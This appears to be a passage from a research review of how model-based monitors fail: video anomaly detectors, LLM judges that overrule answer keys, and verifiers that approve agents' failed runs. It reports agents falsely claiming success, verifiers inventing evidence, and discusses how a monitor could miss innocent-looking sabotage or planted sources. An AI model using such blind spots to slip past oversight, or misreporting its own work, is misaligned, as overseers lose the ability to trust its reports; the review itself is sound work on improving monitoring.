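The paper's results only partly support its further claim that ordinary step-by-step reasoning deepens the bias by focusing the model on the non-criminal parts of the scene. Four ordinary reasoning methods lowered the model's F1 score for naming the type of crime from 48.33% to between 27% and 36%. But all four made it better at detecting that something was wrong, and the best reached 51.73%, almost as high as the crime-focused method. Most of the gain in detection may therefore come from asking more questions, whether or not they are about crime.

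Domingos and colleagues do not report false alarms, and a detector can raise many of them and still have a fairly high F1. In UCF-Crime's standard test set, 140 of the 290 videos are abnormal. A detector that flagged every video would be useless, but its F1 would be about 65%, higher than any detection score in the paper for that dataset.

Two of the other studies do show the downside. Yao and colleagues added to the prompt a list of anomalies to look for, such as fighting and theft. Kim and colleagues checked the setting, the objects and the order of events separately, and flagged a video if any check found a problem. For Yao and colleagues, the table gives the prompt with the highest F1 on each dataset.

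| Study and dataset | Anomalies caught, before and after | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, ShanghaiTech | 4% → 53% | 100% → 81% |
| Yao and colleagues, CHAD | 2% → 34% | 93% → 90% |
| Kim and colleagues, UCF-Crime | 51% → 69% | 100% → 93% |
| Kim and colleagues, UBnormal | 20% → 30% | 97% → 100% |

The loss of precision looks small only because anomalies are common in these datasets. If anomalies were 100 times rarer in ShanghaiTech and the model behaved the same way, precision would be about 4% instead of 81%.

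Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can see the anomalies but needs to be told what to look for. That is plausible, since the model found so few of them when an anomaly was defined as anything "out of the ordinary, unexpected, unsafe". But the improvement may be due partly to a clearer task, because the list specifies what the dataset's makers count as abnormal, which is hard to guess from a three-second clip.

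Concrete questions help in a similar way. Zou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUC of 74.50% on UCF-Crime when the prompt was "Is there any anomaly event?" Six questions about visible actions, such as forced entry or vehicles colliding, raised the AUC to 89.83%, but a list of 42 questions lowered it to 67.17%.

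A list could make a model worse at noticing whatever is not on it. Zou and colleagues tested this with questions based on only seven of the 13 kinds of incident. The model's catch rate rose from 44% to 75% for those seven and from 31% to 61% for the other six. However, the researchers had chosen the seven to represent each cluster of similar incidents. Questions about assault and robbery will probably help a model notice a shooting, but they may not help it notice an event unlike any familiar crime.

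### Modelling what is normal

Detectors that compare clips with phrases are prone to the opposite error. They raise false alarms because normal clips resemble the phrases about anomalies, a problem that Nguetche, Belal and colleagues (2026) call anomaly bias in *VIDE*. Yin and colleagues found that in 94% of UCF-Crime's abnormal test videos, the normal frames were on average closer to the phrases about crime than to those about normal life. This happens because the encoders place pictures and text in different regions of the embedding space, so even a good description of a quiet corridor can be far from a picture of one.

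Models that answer in words can also report crimes that did not happen. In an example from *An Analysis Focused on Womens Safety* (2026), Holmes-VAU, a model trained for anomaly detection, wrongly reported a gun in a man's hands, and Video-ChatGPT wrongly reported a stick.

NOVA and VIDE try to reduce false alarms by improving how the detector represents normal events. NOVA asks a language model for harmless actions that look like each anomaly, such as sparring for fighting, and excludes them from the phrases that describe normal events. It also averages the first 32 frames it samples from the video, giving more weight to those that look least abnormal, and adds the result to the normal phrases to represent that particular scene.

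VIDE builds on an earlier method, PRISM, which averages phrases describing normal events into a single reference point and uses it for every video. PRISM then measures how far each clip departs from that point in the direction of a known anomaly. VIDE estimates what is normal in each video from its least suspicious clips, then moves the reference point part of the way toward that estimate.

Both systems use existing encoders without further training. The table compares their AUC with that of other training-free systems, including Flashback, an earlier phrase-based detector. XD-Violence contains films and online videos, and MSAD contains videos from many scenes.

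| System | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashback | 87.29% | 90.54% | 90.94% |
| PRISM, better encoder | 88.85% | 94.09% | 92.14% |
| Concrete questions (Zou and colleagues) | 89.83% | 90.31% | not reported |
| NOVA | 89.86% | 95.07% | not reported |
| VIDE | 90.32% | 95.94% | 95.33% |

Having some idea of what is normal helps a detector a great deal. When Yin and colleagues used only phrases about anomalies, the AUC on UCF-Crime was 72.50%. Adding normal phrases raised it to 85.62%, and removing ambiguous actions from the normal phrases raised it to 88.79%. Adding the picture of the scene raised it by less than one point. In VIDE, too, removing the step that adapts the reference point to the scene lowered performance by only 0.10 to 0.36 points. Most of VIDE's advantage comes from other changes, such as combining two encoders and averaging over different sets of phrases.

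The benchmarks may partly explain why the scene adds so little. Nguetche and colleagues split PRISM's performance into two parts. The AUC was between 83% and 92% when they gave every clip the average score of its video, but only between 58% and 72% when they removed that average, leaving only differences within each video. The detector was therefore much better at telling which videos contained a crime than at telling when the crime happened, which is what somebody watching a single fixed camera needs to know.

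A scene can also be misleading about what is normal. NOVA assumes that the start of a video is mostly normal, and VIDE assumes that the least suspicious clips are. Nguetche and colleagues show a 27-second video, almost half of it abnormal, on which VIDE did worse than PRISM. They trace most of the loss to a step that blends each clip with others from the same video.

Both systems measure how closely footage resembles a fixed list of anomalies, rather than looking for every departure from normal. NOVA also treats stillness as normal, because its phrases for normal footage describe calm scenes and a later step lowers the scores of frames with little movement. It may therefore miss an illegally parked car, which does not move and looks like any other parked car.

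### A prior about what wrongdoing looks like

Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* that recent detectors across most of the field recognise familiar kinds of trouble but miss departures from what is normal in a particular place. In their example of a boxing match, fighting is normal in the ring but not in the audience. A detector that has learned that fighting is abnormal will tend to flag it in both places.

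The detector in this example has a prior about what wrongdoing looks like, rather than a prior that everything is ordinary. This produces a false alarm at the boxing match, and it can also make the detector miss wrongdoing that looks innocent.

Mumcu and colleagues also distinguish context from location. A model can use general knowledge to recognise that cars belong on roads and not on pavements, but it has to observe a particular site to learn that people there walk across the grass on the left and never on the right.

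To test the argument, they ran four general detectors on StreetScene, a dataset from a single street where the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. They compared the results with published scores for two methods that learn from normal video of that street.

| Method | Where its idea of normal comes from | UCF-Crime AUC | StreetScene AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | Pretrained models | 85% | 49% |
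| EventVAD | Pretrained models | 82% | 53% |
| LAVAD | Pretrained models | 80% | 56% |
| VERA | Pretrained model and labelled videos | 86% | 0% |
| Contextual GMM | Normal video of the street | not applicable | 67% |
| MLLM-EVAD | Normal video of the street | not applicable | 67% |

The first three detectors fell to about the level of guessing. VERA's 0% is an effect of the scoring method. VERA labelled every frame normal, which under the usual convention for ties would give an AUC of 50%, the same as guessing. The failure is still striking because the researchers had included all of StreetScene's abnormal test videos in VERA's training.

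The last two methods had an advantage in this comparison because they had seen normal video of the street, while the first three had no way to learn what was normal there. The result supports the claim that local knowledge matters, but it does not show that general models can't use such knowledge, because Mumcu and colleagues did not test whether a general model would do better with the street's rules in its prompt. They also have a stake in the result, since MLLM-EVAD is their own method, and its score of 67% is modest. MLLM-EVAD uses a multimodal language model to describe activity, so a language model can help detect unusual events if its standard of normal comes from the scene.

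Mumcu and colleagues surveyed 46 papers on video anomaly detection from five leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. None modeled what is normal at each location within a scene, and 16 relied on a language model to define what is normal. NOVA and VIDE came later, but neither paper includes a test on StreetScene, so their high scores are not evidence against the survey's criticism.

General detectors are still useful. They work on a new camera without retraining, and they catch fights, burglaries and falls, which may be all that some users need. Mumcu and colleagues accept this. A detector trained on only one street would also flag harmless novelties, such as a parade. If drivers there always parked illegally, it would learn to treat illegal parking as normal.

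An AI monitor could have the same second prior. If it has learned that sabotage means deleting files or disabling logs, it may miss an action that is harmless in most jobs but wrong in the agent's current one. For example, reading the payroll table is routine for an agent that prepares salaries but not for one that fixes the website. Synthetic attacks would not reveal this weakness if their writers had the same idea of sabotage.

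### Which prior, and how to use it

Every detector needs a prior, because an event is unusual only relative to what is usual. Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026), in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, show why a single general standard is not enough. The same runner is normal on a track but not on a motorway. Suppose a detector compresses each picture *x* into a summary φ(*x*) and decides from the summary alone. If φ(track) = φ(motorway), the detector must give both pictures the same verdict, and one of the verdicts will be wrong.

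The proof is simple and covers only the case in which the summaries are identical. In practice they may be very similar but not identical, which makes the task hard but not impossible. On 1,026 real photographs of this kind, the best earlier detector built on CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders, had an AUC of 61.5%. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general model with no training for the task, reached 73.1%, and a system that represents the subject and its surroundings separately reached 80.2%.

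The effect of a prior also depends on when the model applies it. One of Kim and colleagues' videos shows a car park at night that suddenly gets brighter. The model first flagged this as an anomaly, but the check that considered the setting correctly passed it, because cars with headlights are normal there. Here the prior helped explain something the model had already noticed. In the subway video, the model relied on its expectations of the setting instead of noticing what was there, so it described typical public activity and never mentioned the fight.

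A monitor's operator could therefore ask it to describe what the agent did before asking whether that was normal. The operator could base the standard for normal on other runs of the same job, as systems that compare groups of agent records do. To check that the monitor uses this standard, the operator could insert the same command into the records of two jobs, only one of which allows it. The monitor should flag the command only in the job that does not allow it.

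## Judges that mark from memory instead of from the answer key

Giving a monitor a standard of what is normal helps only if the monitor applies it. Researchers have run a similar test on judges by giving a model an answer key that contradicts what it learned in training.

In reference-based judging, a model receives a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer (the key), and must decide whether the candidate agrees with the key. Researchers often use a language model for this because a program that compares text would reject many correct answers that are worded differently from the key. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.6 Luna to grade mathematical answers that its automatic checks cannot settle. The prompt describes the reference as "ground truth", and the judge must decide whether the answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference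 answer", though no answer can be both if the reference is wrong.

### Replacing the key with a false one

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) deliberately put false answers in the key. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The researchers replaced the original answer, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, an American actor. GPT-4o noted in its reasoning that the key was wrong and marked "Bing Russell" incorrect, even though it was the correct answer by the new key.

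The questions came from four datasets: about 1,000 each from NQ-Open (web searches), PopQA (facts about people and other subjects) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one candidate that gave the original answer and one that gave the false answer, and people checked the results. Thirteen GPT, Llama and Qwen models then graded both candidates by both keys. The main measure is the drop in accuracy:

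gap = accuracy with original keys − accuracy with false keys

The researchers made most of the false keys in two ways. A random swap replaced the original answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name with another's. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's gap was 37.3 points with random swaps and 13.0 with plausible ones. Llama-3.3-70B's gaps were 33.4 and 3.5 points.

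Random swaps lowered the judges' accuracy the most on SciQ. With the original SciQ keys, all thirteen judges were right more than 92% of the time. The table shows how five of them did with random false keys, where a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%.

| Judge | Accepted an answer that matched the key (should be 100%) | Accepted the true answer, which contradicted the key (should be 0%) | Accuracy |
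|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 95.3% |

These judges relied on memory in different ways. A judge marking only from memory would accept the true answer and reject the false one regardless of the key, and Qwen2.5-72B came closest to that. GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, as if it required an answer to agree with both the key and its own knowledge. The small Qwen3 model usually accepted an answer that agreed with either.

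A monitor that has to apply an operator's rules would raise false alarms about actions the rules allow if it behaved like GPT-4o. If it behaved like the small Qwen3 model, it would instead approve forbidden actions that look fine by ordinary standards.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not remove the problem. Within the Qwen families, increasing model size did not reliably help, and some larger models had larger gaps than smaller ones. But the problem was largely absent in GPT-5, the strongest judge in the study, whose gap was at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Training a model to reason may partly explain this, since the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had a gap of 7.2 points on NQ-Open, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version.

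### Whether the judge's own knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues tested whether a conflict with the judge's knowledge causes the gap. They asked each judge the questions and, where its answer differed from the original key, used that answer as the new, false key. With these keys, the gap almost disappeared on NQ-Open. The judges could therefore follow a replaced key, so trouble with the instructions or the answer format does not explain their other failures.

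This control doesn't settle whether the judge needs to agree with the key or only to have no strong belief against it. The original key also contradicted the judge's answers to these questions, yet the judge graded about equally well by it. A judge that always favored its own answer over the key would have done worse with the original key. But the judge had got these questions wrong, so its beliefs about them were probably weak, and it might have followed almost any key. Some of the conflicts were also slight. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the key was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". Testing random false keys on the same questions would settle this.

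Another result suggests that the strength of the belief matters. In one test, the researchers replaced people's names in the key with either very famous or little-known ones, chosen by Wikipedia page views. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names than with the little-known ones. The test varied the fame of the false answer, not of the fact in question. A judge may have enough information about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but less reason to rule out a little-known name.

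On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for stable ones. A judge should therefore have less trouble with an answer key that gives this week's exchange rate than with one that contradicts a textbook.

### Prompts that tell the judge to follow the key

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows the gap in percentage points for each.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
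|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the key | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with replaced keys | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason before grading | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times and take a majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction to use only the key helped most with random swaps, closing about 40% of the gap on NQ-Open. Reasoning reduced the gap for plausible keys but increased it for random ones on these two datasets. It lets a model notice that a key is absurd and then decide not to follow it. In all 50 cases the researchers read where reasoning had turned a correct grade into a wrong one, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the key.

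Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* first checks whether the answer exactly matches one in the key, and calls the judge only if it does not. This check would prevent GPT-4o's most common error, rejecting an answer that matches the key, whenever the match is exact.

### When a judge should doubt the key

A judge that resists a false key may be behaving sensibly. If a key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, a good human marker would assume that somebody had made a mistake. Most judges also resisted random keys more than plausible ones, as a sensible marker would.

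By Bayes' rule, how much a judge should rely on the key depends on how likely its own answer is to be right. Suppose one key in 100 is wrong, and the judge always disagrees with a wrong key. If the judge is right 95% of the time on questions of this kind, it also disagrees with 5% of the correct keys. A disputed key then has about a 17% chance of being wrong, so the judge should normally defer to it. If the judge is right 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to about 91%, and it has good reason to treat the key as suspect.

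Real answer keys do contain mistakes. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of agents' memory, describes a case in which two people marked an answer wrong and the model judge marked it right. The judge had checked the dialogue and found that the key gave an inconsistent weekday.

More often, a key is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that grading against the key wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the key left out a correct answer. A judge can therefore be right to sometimes accept an answer that isn't in the key. This does little to justify GPT-4o's tendency to reject answers that are in the key, because answers that matched a real key were rarely wrong.

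Even a judge with good reason to doubt the key should report the conflict instead of grading by its own answer. Otherwise, a person reading the scores cannot tell whether the candidate failed or the judge disagreed with the key.

### Newer facts and local rules

The defence is weakest when the answer key contains something the judge could not have learned in training. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) had judges decide which claims another model should learn. They gave the judges a source sentence for some claims and told them in the prompt that any source they received was correct.

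Phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 99% of the sourced claims about invented people, about whom it could have no earlier beliefs, but only 30% of the sourced updates to facts about the real world. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, accepted 65% of the claims about invented people and 40% of the updates. The researchers had invented the updates, so the judges were right about the real world when they rejected them, but they would probably treat a real change the same way.

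The judges' caution also helped, as they accepted only 4–6% of the unsourced lies about known facts. In another test, with a simulated judge, the researchers let the system learn a claim whenever a source supported it, even if the claim contradicted what the original model knew. When an attacker planted sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, 65 of every 1,000 claims the system learned were lies, compared with 41 when it relied on the judge alone. A monitor should therefore take its standard from the operator, not from anything the agent can write to.

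Strong beliefs don't reliably protect judges either. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that repeated reports made judges more willing to accept both lies and true updates, even about facts they knew. On claims about invented people, two locally run judges accepted far more lies when given three reports instead of one, even with a note that the reports shared one source. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies.

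For rules, unlike facts, the operator decides what is correct, so the judge has no better knowledge to fall back on. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges could apply different safety policies to users' requests. For example, a service in some countries would need a policy that treats alcohol as an unsafe subject. The judges mostly applied their own standard of what is unsafe, even when the prompt specified a different one.

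The judges were better at using new information. On 194 requests with slang or events from after July 2024, explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges learn from context where their expectations are weak. A monitor might similarly accept an explanation of an unfamiliar tool but ignore a local rule that forbids something usually harmless. This is an inference, because the judges graded requests, not agents' actions.

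### What a judge must be shown

A judge also needs the material that decides whether an answer is right. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant found three passages and answered that they did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range.

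The researchers ran the same three judges with and without the source documents on 1,100 claims, about half of them unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed. Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Providing the document raised accuracy by about twenty points, while the choice of judge changed it by only about two, even though Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

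Some of this is guaranteed by the test's design, since a judge cannot check whether a document supports a claim without seeing the document. The three judges performed similarly in this test, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed enormously when given false answer keys. The choice of judge matters more when the judge is shown evidence that contradicts what it learned in training.

A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on news summarization, where many different summaries can be correct, and on questions with one correct answer.

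| What the judge saw in addition | Balanced accuracy, news summaries | Balanced accuracy, single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Source | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Reference answer | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source and reference | 61.8% | 90.3% |

When the judge was given a correct reference summary along with the article, it flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. This is probably because it treated any fact missing from the reference as unsupported, even when the article contained it. An operator who gives a monitor one example of a normal run might get the same kind of false alarm, because an agent can do most jobs correctly in several ways.

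A judge without an answer key may supply one from memory. On the single-answer questions, a judge that saw only the answer flagged 20% of the correct answers. When it also saw the question, it flagged 54%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and mark against that. This would explain why the judge did worse with more context, but it remains a guess because the two prompts were also worded differently.

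With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, the judge found almost as many errors as with the whole source but raised slightly more false alarms. Giving it a wrong document of the same length was worse than giving it none, and increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and hardly affected how many errors it found. Asking it to restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy on long documents from 70.0% to 66.5%. This is a reason to test whether it helps to have a monitor describe a record before giving a verdict.

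A judge without the right material can do harm if another model acts on its reports. In one test, models wrote answers that met 84% of the requirements in their instructions, such as a word limit. After the models revised their answers in response to criticism from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the answers met only 70%, compared with 87% when the models were simply told to revise. When the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, the share still fell by 8 points. A monitor that does not see the agent's system prompt could have the same problem.

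### Text compared with images

The small models that Li and colleagues tested sometimes gave the usual answer even when a sentence stated otherwise. The judging results show the same failure in much larger models, such as Llama-3.3-70B.

Lee and colleagues' results do not show that models always prefer memory to text. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a simpler test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered about 5,900 questions after reading a passage that contradicted common knowledge, such as one that placed Paris in Asia. The passage alone changed the answer in 46% of cases for Llama, 54% for Mistral and 42% for Gemma. These figures are not directly comparable with Lee and colleagues', because their judges were told to use the key, while these models were not told to follow the passage. Both sets of results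 show that whether a model follows a text depends heavily on the model and the case.

Instructions also had a much larger effect here than in the tests with altered pictures. On a cleaned set of passages that the models had resisted, adding an instruction changed 40% to 99% of the answers, depending on the model and the wording.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave vision-language models a false written statement about a famous person, building or artwork, then asked a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. When the question named a building, Gemma-3-12B gave the country it remembered only 2% of the time and otherwise mostly followed the text. When the question showed a photograph instead, the model answered from memory 83% of the time, although the false statement was still given as text.

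Experiments inside the models suggest a reason. A model starts recalling facts about a subject in its early layers. When it reads a name, it can connect the name to the conflicting statement early enough to suppress this recall. It takes longer to recognise a subject in a picture, and by then it has already recalled the facts.

The difference varied widely. It was small or reversed for Gemma-3-27B, and usually small for questions about years. Ministral-3-8B answered from memory 89% of the time when asked which country a named building was in, so even a plain written statement and a written name rarely stopped that model from answering from memory.

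## Verifiers that approve an agent's failed work

A judge with an answer key can compare an answer with the key, though it sometimes overrules the key. A verifier usually has no key, so it has to work out what finishing the task would require. In the tests of verifiers, the agents fail by mistake, so the verifier does not have to detect deliberate misconduct.

### How a model checks an agent's run

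Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging from an online shop. The agent sees a screenshot of the page, chooses an action such as a click, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it declares the task finished. The verifier, a vision-language model, then receives the request and all the screenshots and actions in order. Software often draws numbered boxes around the buttons or marks where the agent clicked, so the verifier can see where each action took place. The verifier writes out its reasoning and judges whether the agent completed the task. For a robot arm, the verifier receives camera images instead of screenshots.

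Developers use verifiers' verdicts to compare agents, send an agent back to unfinished work, and choose training data. In *Fara-7B* (2025), the developers filtered an agent's training runs with several verifiers, including one that read the screenshots to catch false claims of success. A failed run that passes such a filter becomes a training example for the next agent.

### How often failed runs pass

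*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a dozen models as verifiers on about 1,300 agent runs. The tasks came from VisualWebArena, a set of imitation websites, and OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop programs. The agents completed 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop ones. Scripts with access to the hidden state of each website or computer supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers first repaired faults in the web scripts, which then agreed with human labels on 98% of a separate set of runs.

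The verifier chose between success, partial success and failure, and only "success" counted as approval. The main measures are the share of failed runs that the verifier catches and its bias:

bias = (failed runs approved − successful runs rejected) / all runs

A verifier whose errors are balanced has a bias of zero. Every model had a positive bias, meaning it tended to approve flawed work. The researchers call this tendency "agreement bias".

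Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught 34% of the failed runs, GPT-4.1 Mini 40% and GPT-4.1 64%. GPT-5 did best, at 78%. Most of the models approved at least 90% of the successful runs. The paper gives 50% as the low end for catching failures, but its tables include rates as low as 26%, for Flash-Lite on the web tasks.

Verifiers caught blatant failures far more often than subtle ones. On the desktop tasks, three models caught an average of 89% of the failures that took more than 30 steps but only 41% of those that took ten or fewer. Agents in long runs were often obviously failing, for example by opening one irrelevant program after another. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 42% of the failures of an agent built on GPT-4o but 28% of those of a stronger agent, so as agents improve, their remaining failures may look more like successes.

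In the deodorant task, the agent searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped without comparing prices or paying. The verifier approved the run and described the item as the cheapest. In another run, an agent gave the location of an item for sale without opening the item's page. The verifier approved this run too and wrote that the location was on the product page, although that page never appeared in the run. The location happened to be right, but the verifier had no way to check it. It had a screenshot of the listings and made up what the product page would show.

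### Why more computation did not remove the bias

Andrade and colleagues tried the usual ways of improving a model's answers. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks.

| Method | Failed runs caught | Successful runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without written reasoning | 44% | 91% |
| Written reasoning | 47% | 90% |
| Written reasoning, no "partial success" option | 36% | 90% |
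| Written reasoning, most common of eight answers | 48% | 92% |
| Extended thinking | 55% | 90% |
| Extended thinking, most common of eight answers | 55% | 91% |

A majority vote helps only if a model is right more often than it is wrong. On failed web runs, a randomly sampled answer was right 48% of the time, so the vote often confirmed the mistake. Reasoning helped little because the model frequently used it to justify approval. After one agent bought the first canvas print in its search results, a verifier wrote that the agent had checked the requirements at every step.

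A stricter threshold would not have helped much either. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the model gave 74% of the web runs at least 0.9 out of 1, although fewer than half had succeeded. Recalibrating these scores against runs with known outcomes raised the share of failures caught only from 37% to 40%. Recalibration worked better when the score was the share of eight sampled answers that approved the run. The verifier then caught 68% of the failures, but it approved only 77% of the successful runs, down from 92%. This method also required 605 runs with known outcomes, which an operator may not have.

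### Writing down the standard first

The method that Andrade and colleagues propose, self-grounded verification, splits the check into two steps:

1. The model sees only the request and the first screenshot. It describes how people usually accomplish tasks of this kind.
2. The model receives the full run together with this description, and gives its verdict.

The description of the deodorant task included sorting the products by price, checking the packaging and paying. With this description in its prompt, the verifier detected that the agent had neither sorted by price nor checked the packaging, and it downgraded the run to a partial success.

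| Verifier | Failed runs caught, before and after | Successful runs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% |

The method helped every model in the study, including those trained to reason, but the steps had to be separate. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was shown the run and wrote both the description and the verdict in a single response, it caught 49% of the failed web runs, compared with 47% when it wrote no description. Splitting the same work into two steps raised this to 67%, and a specialised prompt for the first step raised it to 71%. The researchers attribute the difference to models writing a description to match a run they have already seen.

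Missing knowledge does not seem to be the problem. A description from a weaker model worked almost as well (69%), while a verifier with a web search tool and no description caught only 44%.

The researchers also let the verifier send agents back to work with comments. An ordinary verifier raised the share of web tasks completed from 45% to 46%, and a self-grounded one raised it to 54%. On desktop tasks, the share rose from 22% to 24% with the ordinary verifier and to 27% with the self-grounded one. A robot arm that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts alone, 8 of 50 with the ordinary verifier and 16 of 50 with the self-grounded one. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference.

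The stricter verifier rejected good work on 7.4% of the web tasks. The agent usually finished successfully anyway, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. In one of these failures, the user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the verifier required the cheapest across both states, and the agent ran out of steps trying to comply.

### Why stating an expectation helps

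This result looks paradoxical because a verifier checks better when it first writes down what is typical, yet telling models that dogs typically have four legs made them count worse.

The expectation that dogs have four legs predicts what a picture shows, so a model can use it instead of looking. But "a careful buyer sorts by price" describes what success requires, and the verifier still has to check whether the agent did it. The description also gives the verifier a specific question to ask about a step the agent may have skipped. Having a specific question may be what helped GPT-5 with missing parts of pictures.

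Part of the gain comes from the verifier being stricter. If a failed run is the target, the web results for Gemini 2.5 Flash correspond to a rise in sensitivity (d′) from about 1.2 to 1.5 and a fall in criterion (c) from about 0.7 to 0.2. The verifier became somewhat better at telling failures from successes and much readier to report a failure.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, reached the same design through trial and error at Microsoft. Their Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and scores criteria together tailors them to what the agent did. It picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. On 140 runs, it approved 1% of the failures, while two older verifiers, WebJudge and WebVoyager's, approved 22% and 45%. On another 106 runs, it approved 8%, WebJudge 40%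 and WebVoyager's 60%. But it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in each set.

The older verifiers used older models, so Rosset and colleagues switched them to GPT-5.2, the model in their own system. On the first set, WebVoyager's verifier approved 10% of failures instead of 45%, but it rejected 44% of successes instead of 24%. A stronger model can therefore fix much of the over-approval, partly by rejecting more runs overall, whether they succeeded or failed.

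Written criteria introduce errors of their own. Models often add requirements that the user never stated, which the researchers call phantom criteria, and then mark down an agent that did what the user asked. A list written in advance also cannot anticipate every unwanted action, such as buying a warranty along with the product. The Universal Verifier checks the run separately for such side effects. A monitor with a list of required steps would need a similar check, because the list helps it notice a skipped test but not an unwanted action that the list doesn't mention.

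### Whether expectation causes agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues show that verifiers approve too much, but they do not establish why. They suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to give answers people like, and that models have trouble using their stored knowledge. Expectation is another plausible cause. The verifier may have reported the deodorant run as an ordinary purchase because it looked like one. Verifiers also miss more of the failures of stronger agents, which fits this explanation, but subtle failures are harder to spot whatever the cause.

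People also miss agents' mistakes. Human annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly all from success to failure, after Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. Some may have deferred to the verifier, but many had probably overlooked a real mistake.

Verifiers may also approve failed work because they trust the agent's account. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and approved the run. The bias remained when Andrade and colleagues left the agents' written reasoning out of the record. But the record still included some of the agents' claims, because an agent's closing message is part of its last action. One verifier quoted an agent's claim that the least expensive red blanket was in the cart.

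Other evidence suggests that the agent's account matters less than this. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made little difference, and raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 1.6 points. If the judges had simply believed the agent, their accuracy should have fallen.

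Somebody else's claim can also lead a judge to reject successful work. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge queried a database and found that an agent had moved the customer data correctly. But the prompt included an expert's claim that the run had failed, and the judge wrongly deferred to the expert.

A general tendency to agree is a weaker explanation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering yes/no questions about legal texts leaned towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". The phone study likewise found one model that was too permissive and another that was too strict. Individual verifiers may tend to agree, but that can hardly explain a bias that appeared in every model Andrade and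 colleagues tested. Reordering and rewording the possible verdicts did not remove that bias.

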